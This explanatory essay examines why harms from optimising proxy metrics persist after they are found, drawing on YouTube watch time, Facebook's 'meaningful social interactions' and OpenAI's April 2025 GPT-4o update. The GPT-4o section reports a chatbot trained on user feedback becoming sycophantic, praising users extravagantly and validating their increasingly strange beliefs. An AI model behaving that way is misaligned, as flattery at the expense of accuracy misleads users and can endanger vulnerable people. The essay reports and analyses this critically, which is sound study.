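# Why harms from optimising a proxy metric persist after they are found

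## What it means for a harm to persist after it is found

Organisations often optimise a proxy metric, which is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. For example, schools use test scores as a proxy for how well pupils are educated, and governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare. This often works for a while. The metric and the goal diverge when raising the metric no longer serves the goal, or damages it. Sometimes people discover the divergence, describe it accurately, and go on optimising the same metric. There are several rival explanations for this, and an objection that there is much less to explain than it seems.

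### Goodhart's law

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading thumbnails. That year the company switched to watch time, the time viewers spend watching. YouTube explained in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found", and that more viewing also brings in more revenue. Watch time stands in for the actual goal, a satisfied viewer. It is a form of engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, replies or return visits. In a later post on its recommendation system, YouTube conceded that "not all watchtime is equal". The writer, who had spent over a decade building the system, recalled staying up late watching random videos instead of a language lesson that was a click away, which counted as a success when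 measured by watch time.

The general form of the problem is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Most people know a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. Strathern's article, *'Improving ratings'*, was about audits of British universities.

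Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the link between proxy and goal can break. In the regressional case, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so picking the top scorers also picks the luckiest errors. This happens with any inexact metric. In the extremal case, optimisation pushes the world into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, an extra ten minutes of viewing may mean something different for a person who watches nine hours a day than for a person who watches one. In the causal case, the people in charge intervene in a way that breaks the link, as when a teacher simply raises the grades. In the adversarial case, other people break the link by pursuing their own aims. This happened to YouTube within months, when some creators made their videos longer because they thought length would earn them watch time.

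Not every proxy is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how often the goal, and the discrepancy between proxy and goal, take extreme values. Where extreme values of the goal are more common, optimisation stays useful. As extreme discrepancies become more common, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, and further optimisation achieves nothing. The correlation can also turn negative, in which case further optimisation lowers the expected value of the goal.

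A small model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, makes the turn from gain to loss concrete. A recommendation system affects four things: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is their sum. Attention and screen space are finite, so the system faces a constraint:

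A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The designers find C and D hard to measure, so they have the system maximise A and B alone. Suppose A and B start at 2 and C and D at 6 (illustrative figures, not from the paper), for a total of 16. At first there is slack, and the system can raise A and B to about 3.7 without lowering C and D, which lifts the total to about 19.5. After that, every gain in A and B lowers C and D. The total still rises briefly, reaching 20 when all four are at 5, and then falls. The proxy keeps rising past that point, so optimisation continues until C and D reach their minimum. If that minimum is zero, A and B end at about 7.1 and the total at about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if a proxy always rises with the attributes it includes and the process settles, it settles with every omitted attribute at its minimum.

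Whether ending at 14.1 counts as harm depends on the comparison. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* defines two kinds of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the shortfall from the best attainable state, which is 5.9 in this example. Actual proxy loss is the fall from the starting state, which is 1.9 if the system started at 16. If all four had started at 2, for a total of 8, there would instead be a gain of 6.1. Neth argues that an actual loss is certain in the long run if some unmeasured feature already contributes so much that any world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The distinction matters in disputes over real products, because a company can be right that its service has improved since launch even if its critics are right that another metric would have served people far better.

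Neth also suggests that in public policy, people who notice that things are getting worse can just stop optimising. He allows that there may be legal or institutional reasons to continue even after the harm is found, but he sets those cases aside as outside his framework.

### Stopping, repairing, restoring

One person may say of a metric that "it can't be undone" and another that "they could turn it off tomorrow", and both may be right because they mean different things. Here, reversal means ending the harmful optimisation once the divergence is known. Repair means remedying the harm already done, and restoration means bringing back the conditions that existed before anyone optimised the metric.

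A company can reverse course very quickly. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube told Businessworld that the whole company had been working to increase views when it switched to watch time in March 2012, and that views then fell by almost 20 per cent in a day. Most of the videos with misleading thumbnails and titles began to disappear only after that.

*The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) recounts how Wells Fargo, the American bank, used cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, to measure long-term customer relationships. Under intense pressure to sell, employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without the customers' consent. Management can withdraw a sales target with a memo, but repairing the harm means tracing each of those accounts, closing it and refunding whatever it cost the customer. A memo also cannot restore the trust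 that cross-selling was supposed to measure. Evidence that trust never recovered would therefore not show that the bank was unable to stop, and a quick stop would not show that the harm was small.

A reversal can also be partial. When YouTube recognised that some hours are worth more than others, it kept watch time but revised how it was counted. It began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted only four- and five-star viewing as "valued watchtime", and trained a model to predict the ratings of people who had not answered. Fortune (2019) reported that a spokeswoman dated the change to a "focus on satisfaction" to 2016, and that YouTube had two newer internal metrics, one for total time on the site and one for "quality watch time". Predicted star ratings are also a proxy, though probably a closer one. Repeated revision has some theoretical support: in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's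 model, people who keep changing the proxy as conditions change can end up better off where a fixed proxy would have ruined them. But it makes a reversal hard to date, since the new metric may still include the old one.

### Not knowing, and knowing

Some harms persist because nobody has noticed them. Thomas describes researchers who asked which entries in a patient's medical record best predicted a future stroke, and found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies among the strongest predictors. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, had the tests and received the billing code, not who had had a stroke, so the model was largely picking out people who use health care a lot. Until someone noticed this, a hospital relying on such a model would have had no reason to change it. Information is enough to end this kind of persistence. A harm persists after it is found when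 the people who control the metric have good evidence of the harm and the optimisation continues.

A harm counts as found only when the people who control the metric know about it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that knowing their feed is optimised for engagement does not protect users. This is an argument from psychology, not an experimental result, but even if it is wrong, a user who sees the problem can leave or complain but cannot edit the ranking formula.

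People who could not act on bad news have little reason to look for it, so the line between knowing about a harm and not knowing is less clear than it looks. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this with three parties: a vendor of an AI system, a business that deploys it, and a regulator who can penalise the vendor only on evidence. The business can pay to monitor for harm, and evidence of harm gives it some recourse against the vendor, but switching costs reduce that recourse. Effective recourse is δ/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the cost of switching and δ is the recourse available to a customer who can leave freely. As *s* rises, the business monitors less, less evidence reaches the regulator, and the vendor spends less on preventing harm.

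In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the risk of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs (*s* = 9) and no independent audits, the business hardly monitors, and the risk falls only to 37 per cent. Cutting *s* to 1 lowers it to 27 per cent, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these parameters to show the mechanism, so the percentages are not estimates of real risks. Still, the model gives a reason for suspicion when a company says it did not know about a harm, because high switching costs may have made it against the company's interests to look.

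### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of why people tend to learn of a technology's harms too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that avoiding a harm requires both knowing about it and being able to change the technology. His "dilemma of control" is that these two conditions are seldom met at the same time. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. His example was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious to everyone, the car was very hard to change. Croy (1996), in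 *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes this difficulty to the way technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many.

For a metric, the dilemma concerns reversal cost, the one-off losses that whoever controls the metric must bear to stop optimising it. These losses are close to zero on the day of launch, but they grow as teams set targets by the metric and other businesses make plans around it, which has already happened by the time anyone can demonstrate harm. One can model numerically how fast the losses grow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that capable enough AI could make such harms permanent.

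Collingridge did not think entrenchment was inevitable. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, which includes advice on keeping options open and managing entrenchment. He favoured decisions that are easy to correct, where people can find a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much of it is worth paying for without the forecasts Collingridge considered impossible. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that people can often predict harms to some degree.

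Another reason for caution in applying the dilemma to metrics is that a ranking formula can be easier to change than a road network. YouTube began building its recommendation system in 2008, had the whole company working on views by 2012, and dropped views as its target in a day. The dilemma is that change becomes harder with time, but this doesn't establish how hard a given metric becomes to change or who bears the burden of changing it.

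### The rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

Organisations may keep optimising a harmful metric because they cannot give up a measured win. An A/B test, which is a randomised comparison of two product versions on separate groups of users, measures the gain, while the harm stays vague and falls on someone else. Revenue may also depend on the metric, so that stopping means earning less. Users may have adapted through habit formation, where using a product now raises the desire to use it later, so they come back for the harmful version. A network effect, in which a product's value to one person depends on how many others use it, may keep people on a service they would leave if others left too. Another possible obstacle is ecosystem adaptation, in which creators, publishers and advertisers change their work and businesses to score well on the metric. An opposing view is that companies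 drop harmful metrics whenever someone with the authority decides to, and that these supposed obstacles are mostly excuses for not deciding.

From outside, the explanations are hard to separate, since each of them leads to the same observation: the metric stays.

Experiments on users can separate habit from network effects. If researchers pay randomly chosen people to stay off a product for a month, and habit was what kept them using it, they should use it less after the payments stop. If a network effect kept them using it, researchers learn little from having them quit by themselves for a month. It is more useful to ask how much money they would want to quit by themselves, and how much to quit together with everyone they know.

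A company's internal documents can help test explanations that concern the company itself. They can show when its managers learned of the harm, which determines whether the case counts as one of persistence, and what they considered when they chose to carry on. If managers kept a harmful metric even where little money was at stake, attachment to measured wins looks like a better explanation than revenue. But the reasons people write down for colleagues are not always their real reasons. Leaks and lawsuits are also more likely to expose bad cases, so outsiders see few documents from companies that quietly fixed their metrics.

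The most direct evidence comes from forced changes, where a court, regulator or legislature orders a company to stop and any losses become visible. If revenue, use or creators' output falls and stays down, the obstacles were real. Little or no effect would support the view that someone only had to decide to stop, but it wouldn't prove it, because managers may hold back from a loss they only expect. Goodrow, for example, remembered YouTube's 2012 switch as a scary moment, but according to Businessworld it was followed by the second-largest rise in watch time YouTube had seen.

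## The view that companies cannot give up a measured win

Product teams at large internet companies settle many decisions by A/B test, and launch a new version if the numbers they follow go up. One explanation for why harmful metrics persist is that these tests make gains easy to demonstrate and harms hard to demonstrate. After launch, anyone who wants to remove the change has to argue for a visible drop in those numbers. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or dishonest.

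### What an A/B test can detect

How small an effect a test can detect depends on how many users take part. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here *p* is the share of users who do whatever the team is counting, and *d* is the smallest change in that share that the team wants to detect. The rule assumes the conventional significance level of 5 per cent (the chance of finding a difference when the versions don't really differ) and the conventional power of 80 per cent (the chance of detecting a difference of *d*). On a normal distribution these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. The square of their sum is 7.84, which doubles to roughly 16 because both groups contribute random error.

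Suppose half of a chatbot's users come back the next day, and the team hopes a new version will raise this to 51 per cent. Then *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.01, so the test needs 40,000 users per group. A product with hundreds of millions of users can easily run a test of that size.

Now suppose the new version also makes a rare harm more common. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. If a new version raised that share by a tenth, to 0.077 per cent, a test would need about 2.3 million users per group to detect it, 57 times as many as for the return rate. In the test with 40,000 per group, about 28 people on the old version would show the signs and about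 31 on the new one, and chance alone often produces a gap of three. By the same rule, the harm would have to rise by about three-quarters before the smaller test could reliably detect it. Across the whole user base, meanwhile, a rise of a tenth would mean 56,000 more people. (The 0.07 per cent is the share of users who showed signs, whatever the cause, so these numbers illustrate a problem of detection and don't estimate how many people ChatGPT harms.)

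The calculation also depends on somebody measuring the harm. Server logs already record return visits, but in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A test cannot detect a harm that nobody measures, however large the sample. Some harms also take longer to develop than a test lasts, and others reach both groups equally. If publishers respond to a new ranking formula by writing angrier posts, users in the comparison group see those posts too, and the test shows little difference.

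Statistics are only part of the explanation, though. Two groups of 2.3 million are about 0.6 per cent of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025, so OpenAI had enough users for the larger test, although giving a suspect version to millions of people is a poor way to find out whether it is dangerous. Many harms are also common enough to detect with far fewer users. Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* describes a 2019 survey in which about 3 per cent of Facebook's American users had "problematic use", meaning they felt unable to control their use and had trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of it. Detecting a rise of a tenth in a harm that common takes about 52,000 people per group, hardly more than the return-rate test. But the company has to ask people about these problems, because its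 logs don't record them. For common harms, then, most of the bias comes from what the company chooses to measure.

### How a gain becomes the baseline

A company can reject a winning version before launch without any visible loss, because the number of users stays where it was. Suppose instead that the company launches it, and daily users rise from 100 million to 102 million. Managers then set next year's target at 5 per cent growth, or 107.1 million. If someone later shows that the change is harmful and the company removes it, daily users go back to 100 million and the team needs growth of 7.1 per cent to reach the same target. The team also has to explain a visible drop on the dashboard, even though the company managed without those 2 million users a year earlier.

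Targets also tend to rise. The Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* relays a report, based on court filings, that Instagram set a target of 40 minutes of daily use per person in 2023 and planned to raise it to 46 minutes by 2026. If that third-hand account is right, a team that removed a feature that added two minutes of daily use would have had to make up eight minutes in other ways instead of six.

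After a change launches, the burden of proof also moves from its supporters, who had to show a gain, to its critics. To get the change removed, critics have to show that little would be lost, or that a harm the company measures badly outweighs a loss it measures well.

If this explanation is right, a company should act quickly when a change damages a number it already tracks, and more slowly when the change harms something it doesn't track. It should also accept fixes that don't lower the metric it is optimising and refuse those that do. Leaked documents from Facebook can be used to check these predictions.

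### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined during 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites internal documents in which staff worried that users might eventually leave. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed, Facebook's main personalised scroll of posts, would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

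To carry this out, Facebook needed a number for meaningfulness, and staff built one in just over a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, recounts how they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they valued, and used experiments to predict how many new posts people would write after receiving extra likes or comments. They called the resulting metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It gave each interaction a number of points:

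| Interaction | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that some replies to invitations earned 30 points. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, regardless of what they meant. An insult of that length from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as many as nine likes before the likes were adjusted for closeness.

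By the company's own measures, the change worked. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. An internal research note from November 2019, which Metz quotes, called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including revenue. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the note lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains. Users also benefited, since posts from close connections were more trustworthy and people found them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys by Facebook in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

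In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the formula was spreading divisive posts while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. He cited a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had its own reasons to dislike the change to the formula, having lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of the year. But that November a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

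Political parties gave Facebook similar reports. After a research trip to Europe, Facebook staff wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents worked. These are the parties' own explanations, and politicians have an interest in blaming an algorithm. Stars and Stripes (2021), reprinting a Washington Post investigation, includes an outside check by Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender, who found that negative posts by Polish parties became more likely to spread widely after 2018, as the parties had said. But one of the two main parties, Civic Platform, had already turned more negative in 2015, and the other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after the change. Batorski could study only official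 pages, and much of the parties' campaigning happened elsewhere. His evidence is stronger for the claim that the ranking rewarded negativity than for the claim that it made parties negative.

Facebook had the warnings by April 2019. One data scientist then suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Others later focused on downstream MSI, a component that raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health content reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

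In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a proposal to extend the reduction to other kinds of content. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but didn't think Facebook could apply it broadly, and she told colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This condition is a clear example of the baseline effect. Two years earlier MSI had been a new and untested way to estimate whether people were having worthwhile conversations, but now a proposal to make those conversations less toxic could not launch if it materially lowered MSI. Facebook did not begin expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares of political posts until August 2021.

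In India, by contrast, Facebook found in April 2018, three months after launch, that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones. By the end of September it had moved to a mixture of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. Facebook thus responded within five months to a fall in a metric it tracked, but took more than a year to partly fix the harm that parties and publishers described. Part of the gap may have another cause, because falling daily use is easy to define and everyone in the company agrees it is bad, while political negativity is hard to define and people there disagree about whether it is bad. Still, this difference in speed is what one would expect if the explanation is right.

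The history of Facebook's angry emoji is harder to reconcile with this view. Facebook initially gave all its newer reactions, including "love" and "haha", five times the weight of a like. As Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out, the formula was therefore not a special bonus for anger. But a staff member had asked whether the weighting would favour controversial posts, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry emoji's weight in stages, to 1.5 points and then, by October 2020, to zero. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that users got less misinformation and less disturbing content as a result, and that their level of activity did not change.

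Facebook therefore had no measured win to give up for this part of the formula, and managers had hesitated for years over a loss that did not occur. This weakens the view that companies keep harmful metrics because the gains are real. The case fits better with the view that companies keep them because they expect a loss. It also shows that Facebook could remove a harmful component once it decided to. A planning document from July 2020 suggests that appearances played a part in the decision, because staff consulted the communications department on whether zero or half a point would be more "externally defendable".

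It is also unclear why MSI still mattered so much in 2020, since Metz reports that the ranking team had concluded early in 2019 that optimising for it no longer increased the number of sessions on Facebook. Frances Haugen, the former product manager who leaked the documents, suggested in her Senate testimony, transcribed in Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*, that people's bonuses depended on MSI, so a fall in it would have cost them money. She added that this was "just our interpretation", meaning hers and that of the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Zuckerberg may instead have thought that MSI still supported daily use or [advertising income], even if it no longer increased sessions.

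Facebook rejected the general charge. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team for that reason. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's vice president of global affairs, called it false that Facebook ignored inconvenient research, and wrote that some fixes have trade-offs that are worse than the problem. This is a fair point about research in general, since a company that adopted every researcher's proposals would be badly run. But the trade-off in Stepanov's memo was with MSI, and Clegg did not explain why a fall in MSI would have been worse for anyone outside Facebook than the content the proposal would have reduced.

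### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it reversed its decision within a few days. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the company scores them using a mixture of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal can reward sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

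Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times, whose team interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describe how the company chose the update. Engineers made many versions of the model and ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. By then the share of people who came back to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return the next day after using it.

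HH then went to a team called Model Behavior for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge its manner. They said it felt off, was too keen to keep the conversation going and praised the user extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

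OpenAI acknowledges that it launched despite its experts' subjective concerns, because those were the only evidence against good test results and happy A/B testers. In a note on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests override the experts' vibe checks.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. ChatGPT told one user that a café for soggy cereal had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI withdrew HH even though its good A/B test result still stood, which counts against the view that companies cannot give up a measured win. It probably did so because the harm was public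 and embarrassing, and because the gain was only three days old, so nobody had yet set a target based on it.

The version OpenAI restored is better evidence for this view. Staff called it GG, and it dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

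These gains differed from Facebook's because users want better mathematics, and a company that gives it up also harms them. Facebook could set the weight of one emoji to zero, but OpenAI combines many separately tested adjustments in a single model, so it could not remove GG's flattery and keep the better mathematics without further training. It could soften GG's behaviour with instructions, but otherwise it had to choose between whole versions, each with its own mixture of improvements and faults.

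GPT-5, a less validating default model, arrived in August. In the meantime, some people used ChatGPT for many hours a day as it agreed with their increasingly strange beliefs. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. This count doesn't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and OpenAI maintains that the chatbot's causal role is unsettled.

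### Code Orange

OpenAI did work on sycophancy. The company declared a "code orange" over the problem in the spring and put more resources into it, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. GPT-5 followed, and some users disliked it so much that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers in August, before retiring it in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

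In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared another Code Orange, this time about growth. According to four employees who spoke to the Times, he told all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

The target does not prove that OpenAI was willing to bring back flattery. People also return to a chatbot because it is fast and gives good answers, and the company says it tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In the same month, OpenAI reported a 65 per cent reduction in responses that failed to meet its guidelines on mental health. But daily return was one of the results on which HH had won, and six months later staff had a numerical target for daily users, with a deadline. The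 memo's publicly known goals include no comparable target for sycophancy.

Altman went further in December. In a memo declaring a "code red" over competition from Google, he asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. The Journal reports that training on such signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and that some staff had warned about overusing them. The training had also raised daily use, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review. If so, OpenAI's response to the harm was a partial reversal, in which it kept the proxy metric but reduced its weight, much as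 YouTube kept watch time but counted only some of it.

### The audit that Meta did not carry out

Facebook and OpenAI had evidence of harm to debate, but in 2018 Facebook considered and dropped a project that would have produced more. That autumn, employees proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, such as autoplaying video, notifications about likes and endless scrolling. The researchers suspected that these features promoted "frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors" and wanted to identify and correct them. Duffy describes the proposal, which became public in 2026 through a lawsuit by school districts and state attorneys general.

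They suggested bringing in outside experts to add credibility. One candidate was Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist and prominent critic of the industry, but some employees worried that he might recommend changes the product teams would refuse to make. A planning document says the audit could improve users' well-being and might help head off regulation. It also advises teams to consider the possible loss of engagement.

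Facebook never did the audit. A spokeswoman for Meta, as the company is now called, told Duffy that it had done other research on the subject, which had informed parental controls and default safety settings for teenagers. One example of such research is the 2019 survey on problematic use, which Facebook published. The researchers recommended making breaks easier and considering fewer notifications, especially for teenagers. Instagram introduced reminders to take a break in 2021.

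None of the documents Duffy describes gives a reason for abandoning the audit, so we can only infer that the expected loss of engagement was decisive. But the survey Facebook did carry out estimated how many people had a problem, whereas the audit would have examined particular features. A finding that autoplay made people use Facebook against their own wishes would have put pressure on the team responsible to remove it. Employees were already discussing which recommendations the product teams would reject before anyone had collected data. In Burnat and Davidson's model, too, people look less hard for evidence of harm when they expect they can do little with it.

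### What management research adds

Steven Kerr described part of this problem in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Organisations often reward behaviour that is easy to observe while hoping for something else. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for their publications. Kerr argued mostly from such examples, so he explained the problem more than he tested his explanation. On his account, the problem can arise without anyone being confused, since a lecturer may know exactly what the university wants and still write papers because they bring promotion. Haugen's theory applies the same idea to bonuses.

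Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) reports an experiment on what people do after a decision goes badly. Business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some made the first allocation themselves, and others were told that someone else had made it. All the students then learned how the chosen division had performed and allocated more money. Those who had themselves chosen a division that then did badly gave it the most. Staw called this escalating commitment, and suggested that people invest further to justify their earlier choice.

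Escalation fits the two companies imperfectly. Staw's students received bad news about what they were trying to improve, whereas the news Facebook's managers received about their metric during 2018 was mostly good, and the bad news was about other things. The people who launched HH withdrew it within days, although the theory predicts that they would defend it. The theory fits best in April 2020, when Zuckerberg protected MSI. He had personally announced the new ranking, and his ranking team had found a year earlier that MSI no longer increased sessions.

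In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation, accounting researchers' term for managers coming to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. In their experiment, people acting as managers were more prone to this when their pay depended on a single measure of the goal than when it depended on several. One plausible reason is that when people see several imperfect measures, which sometimes conflict, they remember that none of them is the real objective.

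Surrogation, or confusing a measure with its goal, would explain why a proposal to reduce toxic content had to pass a test based on MSI, even though MSI was meant to make Facebook better for people. But at least one person at the company had not confused the two. In a 2018 memo that Metz quotes, a researcher wrote that the financial incentives created by Facebook's algorithms did not appear to be "aligned with our mission", and compared the content to fast food. Perhaps the executives had confused them, or perhaps they understood the difference and preferred the measure. Laboratory studies, in which people briefly act as managers for small stakes, can't show what particular executives were thinking.

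If managers have lost sight of the goal, adding more measures or showing them the evidence may help. If their pay depends on the metric, better evidence will do little until the pay changes. If they are defending their own past decision, the company would do better to have someone else review it.

### OpenAI's promise to listen to its testers

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to stop a launch, and to block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.

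A veto is a good remedy for a fault like HH's. The flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, so a few experienced people could notice it in an afternoon, without needing 40,000 users. A veto gives their judgement the force it lacked in April. But a veto is much less useful against rare harms. If a model endangers one user in a thousand, and only after weeks of long conversations, a tester is unlikely to find the problem. OpenAI would need to look for it in real conversations, as it later began to do.

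The promise also covers only launches, so it does not address a harmful version already in use. When OpenAI published the promise on 2 May, ChatGPT was running on GG, one of the updates that Altman had called too sycophantic a few days earlier. Keeping GG required no new launch, so there was nothing to block. A rule aimed at the baseline effect would have to make OpenAI justify keeping a version with a known fault, just as it must justify releasing one.

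Giving testers a veto also has drawbacks. Many users disliked GPT-5 because it seemed cold, and some had lost something they valued. Testers can mistake their own taste for users' interests, so always siding with them would sometimes be wrong. Also, OpenAI itself enforces the promise, and it does so under pressure from competitors. The Journal reports that in December 2025 executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. The report doesn't say that those employees objected to the model's behaviour, so this wasn't necessarily a breach.

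The strongest evidence that OpenAI keeps its word would be a version that won its A/B tests but that OpenAI withheld because testers objected to it. Outsiders would not normally hear about such a version, so OpenAI would have to publish which launches it has blocked and why.

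## The view that revenue depends on the metric

A promise to block harmful launches is harder to keep when blocking them costs money. A company that earns its income from the behaviour a metric counts will earn less when it stops optimising that metric. Unlike the explanation based on attachment to a measured win, this one doesn't assume that managers are confused. They may fully understand the harm and decide that they can't afford to end it.

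### How advertising income depends on time

Services such as Facebook and YouTube are free to most users and sell their attention to advertisers. Their income is roughly:

revenue = users × time per user × adverts per hour × price per advert

For example, if a million people each spend 30 hours a month on a site, see 20 adverts an hour, and advertisers pay $5 per thousand adverts, the site earns $3 million a month. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) use a more detailed version of this formula, in which the platform can show some people more adverts than others. They note that advertising brings in over 97 per cent of the revenue of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

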